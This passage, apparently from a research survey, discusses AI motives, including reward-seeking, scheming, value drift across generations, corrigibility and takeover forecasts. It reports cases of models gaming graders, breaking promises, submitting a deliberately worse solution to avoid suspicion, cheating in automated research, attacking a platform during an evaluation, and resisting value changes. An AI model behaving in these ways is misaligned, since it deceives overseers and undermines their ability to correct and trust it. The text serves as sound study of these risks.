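A motive could also affect which tasks a model takes on without affecting how well it does them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) looked for such motives by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was dull, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. Yudkowsky's best-known example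 of a value an AI might lack was boredom, and these models at least behave as if they get bored.

The models also preferred questions they could answer very helpfully and avoided risky ones, as their developers would want. But they avoided questions with an unwelcome honest answer even more strongly. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a user who sees only polite answers would never notice which questions the model avoids.

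Wang and colleagues let models write about whatever they wanted, then composed questions that those texts would answer. Nearly every model's favourite questions came from this set, which the researchers labelled "leisure". Models may enjoy these subjects, or they may just choose the questions whose answers come most easily to them. Either way, developers do not seem to have trained models to have these preferences. Developers often reward models for dull work, and nothing obvious in training explains why models prefer technical jobs to real estate.

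Boredom and a reluctance to give bad news are familiar human traits, so these results fit the idea that a model's motives come from human writing. But no model in these experiments had much to gain by hiding a motive, and none of the tasks offered it any power.

### Three motives behind the same score

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses a theory called the behavioural selection model to narrow down the many goals that are consistent with good behaviour in training. The theory treats motives as competitors and identifies which ones lead an AI to act in ways that make training keep those motives.

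An action in training has a chain of consequences. It earns a score, the score strengthens whatever thinking produced the action, that thinking influences the finished model, and the finished model affects the world. An AI can aim at any link in this chain. A fitness-seeker aims at the score itself, or at being the AI that people go on to use. A schemer aims at a later outcome that it can get only after people have given it power. A third kind of AI has a mix of proxy goals, such as pleasing the user or getting a certain type of test to pass. In principle, all three can do equally well in training, but they would do very different things if they came to control the world.

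| Motive | Why it leads to high scores | What the AI might do once in control | Are its values alien? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | The AI wants high scores, or wants to stay in use | Seize the scoring process, or make sure nobody can replace it | Yes, if it wants the score whatever the score measures |
| Scheming | High scores bring power that it can use later | Pursue its long-term goal | It depends on the goal, which could be almost anything |
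| Patchwork of proxies | Each small aim went along with high scores in training | Pursue some mixture of its aims | Some parts may be: flattery is human-derived, but a quirk of the test software is not |

People usually want good marks and promotions because these lead to opportunities or show that someone thinks well of them. A pure reward-seeker, by contrast, would be just as satisfied with a high score that nobody ever read, so its goal would be alien even though people built the scoring system. An AI that wanted its developers to be pleased with its work would be closer to having distorted human values, but it could be very hard to tell from a pure reward-seeker in training.

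Redwood Research expects some fitness-seekers to be more dangerous than others. An AI that wants a high score on its current task has little reason to take over the world unless the task lasts long enough for a takeover. One that wants to stay in use has a stronger reason, because nobody could replace it if it had total power.

Redwood Research also gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer has to remember that it wants high scores only for the sake of something else, and that it should stop pursuing them when they no longer help. It never uses the second part during training, so that part may disappear, leaving an AI that simply wants to do well. Redwood Research is not certain that either kind will appear.

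A schemer's goal need not be alien. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave a model the benign goal of helping as many people as possible, and found that training that never rewarded scheming could still amplify it. A control model without the traits they had implanted mostly did not scheme.

An AI with exactly the goals its developers intended should also score well, but mistakes in the scoring put it at a disadvantage. Suppose 20 of 1,000 programming tasks have faulty tests that an AI can pass only by cheating. An honest AI passes 980 tasks and a fitness-seeker passes all 1,000, so training favours the fitness-seeker. Developers can reduce this advantage by telling the model that it may cheat on such tasks, since a well-meaning AI can then earn the same score.

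Developers might also identify a reward-seeker by truthfully offering it control of its own reward in a sealed environment. A pure reward-seeker would accept an offer it believed, even if it knew that its developers would then retrain it. A schemer would probably decline to stay in use. As an invented example, suppose a developer initially thinks its model has a 30% chance of being a reward-seeker, 10% of being a schemer, 40% of having a patchwork of aims and 20% of having the intended goal. If a reward-seeker would accept 80% of the time, a schemer 5%, a model with a patchwork of aims 10% and a model with the intended goal 1%, a refusal lowers the chance of a reward-seeker from 30% to 8% but raises the chance of a schemer from 10% to 13%.

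Redwood Research worries that developers in a race will keep retraining their models until such warning signs disappear. They could end up with an AI that hides its motives well instead of one with better motives.

### Signs that models care about their scores

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the scoring to find out whether the models wanted what their developers want or just a high score. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, had access to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points during its reinforcement learning.

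Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader, the automatic process that scores its work, rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, but could complete its programming task only by using it.

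| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest mostly when it thought honesty would earn a higher score. In some cases it wrote out the conflict in its reasoning and then sided with the grader.

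Højmark and colleagues tested whether later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, and so more responsive to anything they read. They used trivial conflicts, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code, and set the grader, OpenAI's leadership, users and an imaginary European law against one another in pairs. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning had made o3 care more about the grader in particular.

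Training that led models to cheat had a similar effect. In an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style grew from 33 to 86 percentage points after another group's training led it to tamper with its tests. In a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift grew from 2 to 15 points.

These results have limits. The versions of o3 came from a single training run and had no safety training, most of the tasks were short, and the invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks high scores for their own sake or for some further purpose, so their method can't distinguish fitness-seekers from schemers.

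Other models have also shown such signs. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about what a grader would probably check. Even when neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading, a monitor of its internal activity found signs that it had a grader in mind in about 5% of training episodes. A version of Claude Mythos that had obtained the correct answers without permission deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That looks more like trying to avoid detection than simply seeking a high score.

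In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked, not stealing the answers. This is consistent with fitness-seeking, because the agents cared about what the scorer would accept. It is also consistent with a patchwork of aims that includes great persistence, since passing the evaluation was their assigned task. It fits patient scheming less well, because a schemer trying to gain people's trust would have had good reason to avoid such a conspicuous attack.

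### How far each position gains

Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that training would produce motives nobody had asked for, and the evidence supports them. OpenAI's developers did not want a model that is honest only when honesty is rewarded. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI to have a tangle of drives that nobody could guess in advance, and a wish for high scores is about the easiest goal to guess from the way developers train models. An AI dominated by this wish would be as alien as a paperclip maximiser, but its goal would be much less mysterious.

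Marks and colleagues could reply that a model which works for the grader is playing a familiar human character, the student who learns only what will be on the exam. Their theory can explain how a model knows such a character. It doesn't explain as easily why o3 moved so far towards it over one training run, unless reinforcement learning selects whichever character scores best. That is quite possible, and the character might bring other student-like traits with it, such as relief when the exams are over, whereas a pure reward-seeker would never want them to end.

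The results are harder to reconcile with Heylighen's view that a language model has no goals except those its users give it. When later versions of o3 believed that the grader's criteria differed from what users wanted, they tended to follow the grader's criteria. Wang and colleagues also found that models had preferences about work, though no user had asked for any.

The most direct evidence from present models is for distorted human values. Models have narrower values than any nation, give odd weights to different people's lives and avoid unwelcome truths. But surveys and forced choices are much better at finding distorted human values than alien ones, because researchers write the questions about things people care about. Questions about tradition and benevolence, for example, would not have revealed o3's interest in its grader.

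More capable models agree more with one another and are more opposed to taking power by force, which people who think that intelligence leads to the right values could cite as evidence. Models would agree more if they were discovering the same moral truths, but also if they had been trained on the same text. At least one model also valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, and it is hard to see what moral truth would justify that.

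Reinforcement learning matters most for the motives of future models, because companies keep using more of it and an intelligence explosion might use far more. Højmark and colleagues want companies to check for reward-seeking throughout training. If companies repeated the promise experiment on their newest models before and after safety training, they could see whether that training closes the 78-point gap. A small gap that stayed small as models became more capable would support the view that AI will have human-derived values, provided that the models had not learned to recognise the experiment.

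## Whether values would survive the explosion itself

The models that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 would probably not be in control after an intelligence explosion. They would help build their successors, which would help build the next generation, and so on. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that AI is already beginning to change how AI gets built. The AI that ended up in control might be dozens of generations removed from any model people had examined. o3's interest in its grader would matter only if later generations inherited it.

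### Why an agent would protect its goals

Häggström argued that a paperclip maximiser would not change its own goal, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a supplement to their book. An AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible would try to stop anyone else from changing its goal, because that would lead to fewer cubes, even if it placed no value on keeping that goal. The argument is older than their book, and Bostrom credits it to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that advanced AIs would have certain basic drives unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

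Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same final goals is in a sense even more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself need not mind losing one copy if another with the same goals carries on. But he lists some situations where an agent might change its goals on purpose. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a deal. It might want to become more compassionate. Or it might delete part of a complicated goal because that part is never likely to be useful enough to justify the storage space it takes up. The first reason would not apply to an AI in sole control, since it would have nobody to make deals with.

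Some evidence suggests that models protect their goals. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences. In the study by Mazeika and colleagues, larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. Claude was resisting training to do things it considered unethical, so this tendency could preserve human-derived values as well as alien ones.

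The argument works best for an agent with one clear goal. The AI that wants cubes can judge any proposed change by counting cubes, but an AI with dozens of conflicting drives has no single standard. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they do not know precisely what those values are. In this respect, present models are probably more like people than like the cube maximiser.

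### An AI that cannot trust its successor

Even an AI with a perfectly clear goal needs a way to pass it on. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that an AI building a smarter AI faces the same danger that people face when they build one. In his example, a paperclip maximiser builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on. Copying the goal exactly might not help. If the original counts only the paperclips it makes itself, its copy will count only its own, and the two will compete for the same resources.

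Salib, a law professor, thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising that an improved AI might not share their goals, and making sure that it does. He expects the second to come before the third, since people can already see the danger but don't know how to remove it. A roughly human-level AI would then prefer to wait before improving itself, so he predicts that progress would level off for a time at about that level if the AIs could decide.

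Progress has sped up instead, but this hardly tests his prediction, because companies decide what to build and the models do the work they are given. A more serious problem is that some improvements are safe for the AI that makes them. For example, running the same network on faster chips doesn't change its goals. A simple goal is also easier to check in a successor than a complicated one, so a paperclip maximiser could improve itself with less risk to its goal than an AI that cared about friendship, art and freedom. An AI that only wanted a high score on its current task would have no reason to wait, since it wouldn't care what its successor wanted. If Salib is otherwise right, caution would slow down the AIs with the most complicated values most.

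Once an AI can both improve itself and make sure the improved version shares its goals, those goals could last indefinitely. The first AI with both abilities may therefore matter more than the first capable AI or the last one. Until then, values could change in at least three ways.

### Drives that conflict

The first is reflection. Suppose an AI wants to please people and also to tell them the truth, and it notices that these often conflict. It could give up flattery, give up honesty, or alter people so that the truth always pleases them. The last option would satisfy both drives but horrify almost everyone. The AI's existing drives will determine which option it chooses.

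Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a flawed AI would repair its own values. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* they argue that it would fix only what it already counts as a flaw. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* gives the example of an AI that would want to correct a habit of making wrong predictions about biology, but not a wish to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall.

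Yudkowsky and Soares also expect reflection to remove some human-like drives that training happened to produce. Curiosity, for example, is a rough guide to which information is worth having. An AI that became able to calculate the value of information directly could delete its curiosity as obsolete, unless it had grown fond of it. People are fond of their curiosity, but Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why an AI should be.

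Work by Marks and colleagues offers a possible reason why reflection could improve an AI's values. If an AI assistant is a character built from human writing, it may have learned both human traits and what people think of them. People write with affection about curiosity and with embarrassment about flattery, so such a character might keep its curiosity and try to stop flattering. Reflection would then improve an AI that started close enough to human values, but this would not help an AI whose strongest drive came from its scoring software.

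Small differences at the start could also have large effects. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a single thought they had one day when they were about six, and who doubt that the same thought would have mattered as much on another day. If an AI's reflection is that sensitive, two copies of the same model could end up with different values, and testing one would reveal little about the other.

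### Goals whose terms no longer apply

An AI's values can also change because it learns something. Suppose an AI wants people to be happy, and then discovers how to run human minds on computers. It can now make a million identical copies of one happy person. Its original goal hasn't changed, but that goal doesn't specify whether the copies count as a million people or one. If the AI decides on a million, it has a reason to fill space with copies of whichever mind is happiest, which is close to utilitronium. If it decides they are all one person, it has a reason to make a great variety of people instead.

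Carlsmith describes this as a problem of philosophy. People learn a word like "honest" from ordinary cases, then argue about how to extend it to strange ones, adjusting their principles and intuitions until the two fit. He doubts that there is always one correct extension. Whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments may depend on how someone develops their moral ideas, and people may care that an AI develops those ideas as they would. He thinks very capable AIs will probably be able to do this philosophy as humans would, since they will be able to predict where people's reasoning would lead, but he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it.

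Many borderline cases don't matter much. If you value life and come across a self-replicating pattern in a computer, you may not be sure it is alive, but the features that make you unsure also make it less important to you. Borderline cases matter more for a maximiser because it goes looking for them. Yudkowsky has said that people couldn't build a true paperclip maximiser even if they tried, because the AI would end up making things that it classed as paperclips but they did not.

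Carlsmith's main example of a borderline case that can't wait is manipulation. A superintelligence that explains anything to people will influence what they believe and want, and it will know in advance roughly how. The everyday idea of manipulation developed among people of similar intelligence and gives little guidance about when such influence is wrong. An AI that extended the idea badly could gradually change human values to suit its own, and people might not object, because by then they would agree with the result.

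### Errors that add up

The third way is copying error. If each generation keeps 95% of what matters in the values of the one before, about 60% remains after ten handovers (0.95^10). The outcome depends heavily on the accuracy of each step and on whether anything restores what was lost.

| Kept at each handover | Left after 10 handovers | Left after 30 | Left after 30 if each generation restores a fifth of what is missing |
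|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 71% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 83% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 99.6% |

These figures are invented, but they show that modest repair can do more than a large gain in accuracy. With a fifth of the missing values restored each time, the total never falls below 83%, even at 95% accuracy. Repair needs something outside the AI that still contains the original values, such as people or a written record. Someone must also want to make the repair, and an AI that has stopped caring about something won't want to restore it.

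The 60% could mean that every value survives in a weaker form, or that some values survive intact and others disappear, and the difference matters. Suppose there are ten separate values, each with a 5% chance of vanishing at every handover. After ten handovers, about six are left on average, and the chance that all ten survive is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If losing even one value could destroy most of what makes the future worthwhile, as Yudkowsky thinks, ruin is almost certain.

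*When AI Builds Itself* (2026) describes model collapse, a result published in *Nature*. Researchers trained each model on the output of the one before it, and quality fell with each generation, with rare material disappearing first. If values behave like other content, a chain of models that learned mostly from each other would lose the concerns of small minorities before those of the majority. Developers can slow this loss by continuing to include human writing in the training data, and they still have all the writing that went into the first models.

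Selection can make matters worse even when copying is exact. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of models whose beliefs each had two numbers, one for how well the belief scores on a safety test and one for how much good it does. Models with high scores left more descendants. If the two numbers follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the share of beliefs that score well but do harm starts at

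1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

The figure is 25% when the test is unrelated to real value and about 10% when the correlation is 0.8. In a version of the simulation where 10% of the beliefs came from a deceptive group that scored as well as the good ones, harmful beliefs with good scores made up 32% of the final population. Deception fell significantly only when the simulation combined random changes to beliefs, adaptive tests, and improving evaluators. The percentages mean little for real models, whose beliefs are not independent points on a graph, but companies choose which models to build on partly by their test scores.

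An AI in sole control could avoid most of these losses. It could copy its network exactly instead of training a new one, and because no rival could catch up, it could spend a century testing a successor. Values are therefore most likely to change during the explosion, when companies or AIs are in a hurry.

### Handing alignment research to AI

People could try to correct these errors as they arise, but in a fast takeoff they could not check each generation of AI without help. Companies plan to have AI do much of this work, and there is now some evidence of how well it does.

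Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the score and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. It was a geometric mean over several tests, so a method had to improve on every test to score above zero. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that made the model noticeably less capable.

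The best methods reduced all ten faults, and they also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The contest was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But revising quickly and cheaply is much of what makes AI useful for this work, and the agents cost about $4 an hour.

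In an experiment closer to a real handover, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the trained model scored close to the released model on the same ten faults. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the related problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Any generation that oversees a more capable successor will face this problem. According to Anthropic, the agents recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision would otherwise lose on one set of conversations. This took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

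Chen and colleagues found cheating by agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded it. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the test, and some hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. The monitors caught this small share, but nobody knows how much cheating they missed.

All of this research could be measured by a score. Much alignment research has no such score, so people must judge what the results mean, and they often judge badly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that current models already produce convincing but false mathematical proofs and oversell unfinished work, and that this seems to get worse on harder tasks. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but that may change as AIs take on work that is harder to check.

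Undetected errors could spoil a whole chain of handovers. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that even if the first generation is honest, the assessments could be badly wrong. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AIs also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

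Their most important point is that many studies may add little evidence if their errors aren't independent. Suppose ten studies all find that the next model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are unrelated, but 10% if they all rely on the same assumption and are wrong only when it is false. Copies of one AI share their training and probably many of their assumptions, so a thousand studies by such copies may provide little more evidence than one. In most sciences, later results expose this kind of mistake, but here the first clear sign could be an AI taking over.

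Chen and colleagues don't dispute this. They chose faults that existing tests could measure, and they suggest that people keep choosing or building the tests. If that division of labour continues through an explosion, the values most likely to survive are the ones somebody has made a test for. Honesty would have a good chance, but a taste for wilderness or respect for other people's religions might not. The result would be distorted human values, even if nobody intended it and no AI had an alien goal.

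### Whether the first systems only need to obey

Carlsmith thinks much of this discussion sets the wrong standard. He borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between sovereign and corrigible AI. A sovereign AI has values so good that people could let it run the universe without ever correcting it. A corrigible AI has imperfect values but follows instructions, accepts correction and doesn't try to take over. Carlsmith accepts that present methods can't produce a trustworthy sovereign AI, and he doesn't want anyone to try at this stage. He notes that even an AI with perfect values would probably take control if it could. He wants the first very capable systems to be corrigible, so that people can use them to make later ones safer.

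Strange motives may be tolerable in a corrigible AI because they only rule out certain actions, and other aims decide among the rest. Human honesty works this way when someone refuses to lie today even if that leads them to tell five lies next week. Suppose an AI is constrained in the same way by a slightly inhuman version of honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". It will behave well as long as the two concepts agree on the actions that matter, such as lying to seize power. An AI that tried to fill the universe with schmonesty would be much more likely to end up in situations where the two concepts disagree. Carlsmith knows of arguments that slightly wrong values make for a worthless future, but of no comparable argument that slightly wrong obedience leads to a takeover.

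Two months before Carlsmith's essay, Yudkowsky and Soares argued against relying on corrigibility in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, which accompanied their September 2025 book. They agree that corrigibility would be very useful but call it "anti-natural", because solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and an instruction to stop is an obstacle to whatever the AI is doing. They also expect training to produce a proxy for obedience that works in tests but fails in a much more capable AI.

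Their supplement on shutdown buttons describes an attempt to solve a simple version of the problem mathematically. An AI is meant to pursue one goal until someone presses a button, then switch to shutting itself down. If it cares only about the first goal, it will stop people from pressing the button. Suppose instead that it gets points for the first goal while the button is unpressed and for a clean shutdown afterwards. If it expects 10 points from carrying on and 6 from shutting down, it will still stop people from pressing the button. Designers could rescale the points so that both options are worth 10. But if a setback then cuts the value of carrying on to 7, the AI gains 3 points by frightening someone into pressing the button. Mathematicians worked on the problem in workshops and found no good solution. A solution would also have to make the AI put the same button in every successor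 it builds.

Carlsmith objects that this line of work assumes an agent that always maximises one consistent score, and he doubts that a corrigible AI would work that way. The puzzle seems to apply more to such maximisers than to language models, which developers can usually stop without resistance. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms suggests avoiding the problem by making obedience the AI's only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist. Almost nobody has tested this idea.

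Recent evidence partly supports the other half of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that had no honest solution. Such cheating is much less serious than resisting shutdown, but it is the habit Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which a persistent problem-solver treats rules as obstacles. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI forbidden to lie could look for a way to take power without lying, or build a second AI that is willing to lie. He hopes that people can limit an AI's opportunities as well as its motives, and that the first useful systems won't be capable enough to get around both kinds of limit.

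Under Carlsmith's plan, the values of the early systems would matter less than whether their obedience survived each handover. If it did, the last AI's goals would come from whoever was instructing it. If it failed at one of the handovers, the AI in control would have whatever motives developers had tolerated because they expected it to obey. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on a full superintelligence with strange motives, and wants the early systems to find an alternative before anyone builds such an AI. Much of that research would have no ready measure of success, so people would find it hard to tell whether the AIs had succeeded.

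## How likely each outcome is thought to be

Most published estimates of AI risk cover takeover or extinction, and few cover what the AI in control would want. The most detailed exception comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. To write it, the group had to decide what the AIs wanted. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes six kinds of goal, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave a probability for each.

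### Six kinds of goal

The probabilities are for Agent-3, a fictional AI from the middle of the scenario. It does the work of human engineers ten times faster and more cheaply, and 200,000 copies of it do research at the company that made it. The developers have written down how it should behave, but about 95% of their research effort goes into making it more capable, and the scoring is almost entirely automatic.

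Agent-3 might adopt the goals written for it. A company that tries to train an AI to be helpful, harmless and honest may succeed. But scorers can only reward what looks honest to them, so training encourages lying whenever a convincing lie scores better than the truth.

Agent-3 might instead adopt what the developers intended, even where that differs from the document they wrote. It would be clever enough to know what they meant. But the hundreds of people on the project don't all want the same thing, and their intentions affect training less directly than the document does.

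Kokotajlo thinks a partial success is more likely, in which the AI learns only some of the goals. It will probably learn never to threaten to kill users, since following that rule loses it no points for helpfulness, but it may not learn to refuse to help with unethical schemes, since each refusal does lose points. The meaning of a rule can also change. Suppose the document tells Agent-3 to act in humanity's best interests. Agent-3 would finish fewer tasks if it stopped to ask whether humanity would be better off with slower AI progress, so training favours the convenient belief that its work is good for everyone. But Kokotajlo is unsure whether a misaligned AI would still think about its goals in its developers' terms.

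Agent-3 might instead want high scores, like the fitness-seekers Redwood Research describes. Conflicts between the score and its other goals would push it toward wanting high scores, but such conflicts may be rare, and training eventually ends. People also learn through rewards in the brain, but few besides drug addicts are obsessed with those rewards.

An AI might instead pursue a proxy for the score. Kokotajlo's example is a network that learned to head for the corner of a maze where the cheese usually was, much as the video-game network learned to go right rather than look for the coin. If Agent-3 had trained on thousands of computer games, it might want to make score counters go up, and a counter in its messaging software could distract it from its work. Kokotajlo also includes instrumentally convergent goals in this category, since an AI that keeps finding knowledge, resources or power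 useful may come to want them for their own sake. The main objection is that the intended goals would also be decent proxies, so training might produce those instead.

Everything else goes into a group called "other". It includes goals from science fiction about AI, conclusions the AI reaches by moral reasoning, an objective morality that all clever minds discover, and whatever goal is simplest for a network to learn. Most possible goals belong here, but it is hard to explain why an AI would end up with any particular one.

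The percentages below are each forecaster's probability that a given kind of goal will feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. The last column shows whether each goal reflects alien values, distorted human values or endorsed human values.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland | Alien, distorted or endorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The written goals | 25% | 5% | 40% | Endorsed if most people would accept what the company wrote; otherwise distorted |
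| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% | Endorsed if most people would share the intentions; otherwise distorted |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% | Distorted |
| High scores | 50% | 5% | 20% | Alien |
| Proxies and instrumentally convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% | Unclear: a wish for approval is human-derived, but a wish for rising counters is hardly so |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% | Unclear: could be anything from paperclips to moral truth |

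Proxies are especially hard to classify as alien or human. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could develop curiosity or boredom because they are useful in training. Both would seem very human, but if they arose only because they were useful, their content would not come from people.

Each column adds up to 250% or more because an AI can have several kinds of goal at once, so the table doesn't give the probability that Agent-3's values would be alien. The first three kinds of goal all come from people, and the probability that at least one of them would be prominent is at least the highest of their three percentages and at most their sum. That range is 70% to 100% for Kokotajlo, 40% to 75% for Larsen, and 50% to 100% for Lifland. All three forecasters therefore see a substantial chance that human concerns would play some part.

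All three also give at least 80% to an "if-else" mixture, in which the AI switches between goals. For example, Agent-3 might pursue high scores 95% of the time and follow its written rules only when they clearly forbid something. Larsen and Lifland think a weighted mixture, in which the AI balances its goals all the time, is just as likely, but Kokotajlo gives it 40%. After a takeover, an AI that always gave some weight to people might leave them a small but ample share of the universe, while one that switched between goals might leave them everything or nothing, depending on which goal its new situation triggered.

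Even if these percentages were right for Agent-3, they might be wrong for the AI that ended up in control, because the AIs' values become more alien with each generation in the scenario. Agent-3 has a heavily distorted version of its written goals, while its successor, Agent-4, values things like power and resources for their own sake.

### How the forecasters arrived at their numbers

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said the group wrote the list because they didn't know what goals the AIs would have. They had to choose one for the story, and they chose instrumentally convergent goals. He recalled giving that outcome "maybe 10% or 20%" and said any other specific goal would have been unlikely too. The table's figure of 50% to 80% is much higher because that row covers a broader category, which includes this outcome.

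Lifland said the AIs in the story turn against people because that was the group's median view before work began. He said such a view was hard to change, though the group tried to stay open. He also said he was generally confused about how likely alignment is to go well. He would like to build a model that starts with the goals a particular training process could produce, then calculates how far testing and retraining narrow them down. The group has similar models for the speed of AI progress, but a model of goals would need real weights in place of the invented ones in the example with 100 goals.

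### Soares's predictions

Soares has been much more confident. In 2022 he argued that people need superintelligence for a very good future, but that the kind they are likely to build by default would ruin it. He sorted possible futures into seven grades, from strong utopia to strong dystopia. He was highly confident that if a misaligned superintelligence took control, the result would be the grade in which the universe is nearly worthless and has no conscious experience, such as one full of microscopic squiggles. He gave strong dystopia, in which something makes the universe as bad as it can, a probability of less than 0.5% in every scenario.

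His confidence depends partly on his view of consciousness. He was about 90% sure that if someone made hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He also expected a misaligned AI to do worse than a random extraterrestrial species, which would at least have evolved.

One of his estimates assumed that people would never build superintelligence. In that case, he thought there was a 50% chance that extraterrestrials would eventually overrun them, a 30% chance that an AI built by extraterrestrials would, and a 20% chance that people would keep control of their part of the universe. He graded the likely results of each case and weighted them by these probabilities. A worthless, unconscious universe was still the most likely outcome, at 42%.

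One reader was surprised by Soares's confidence about misaligned AI and gave the worthless, unconscious universe only a 60% chance, a mediocre universe with conscious beings 10%, and a universe worse than an empty one 30%. The reader reasoned that developers train AI on targets that mean something to people, such as predicting what humans will do, but that aren't quite what people want. An AI that took such a target to extremes might create something recognisably human and terrible. The 30% is therefore roughly the chance the reader gave to one bad kind of distorted human values. The reader had lowered it because other people disagreed, and would otherwise have given the worthless and terrible universes about equal chances.

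Another reader objected that the definitions largely determined the result. Soares also graded a future in which people succeed in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want, and that future is good almost by definition. His grades show what he expects if alignment fails, but not how likely it is to fail. In the 2025 Persuasion interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he called everyone's death "the most likely outcome" of building superintelligence but didn't give a probability.

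### Estimates of takeover and extinction

Others have estimated the chances of related outcomes. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thinks current methods produce models that pursue high scores. If such a model took over, its values would probably be alien.

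In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo says that AIs are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. But he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if the United States and China agree to slow down and check on each other, as his group proposes. The group puts the chance of such an agreement at 5% to 20%.

The chance of extinction also differs from the chance of takeover. Christiano wrote in *My views on doom* (2023) that there was a good chance of a bad future without extinction, for example one in which AIs take over but don't kill everyone. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone at less than 50%, since keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. If he is right, and only a misaligned AI in control could cause extinction, a 10% chance of extinction would imply a chance of misaligned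 takeover above 20%.

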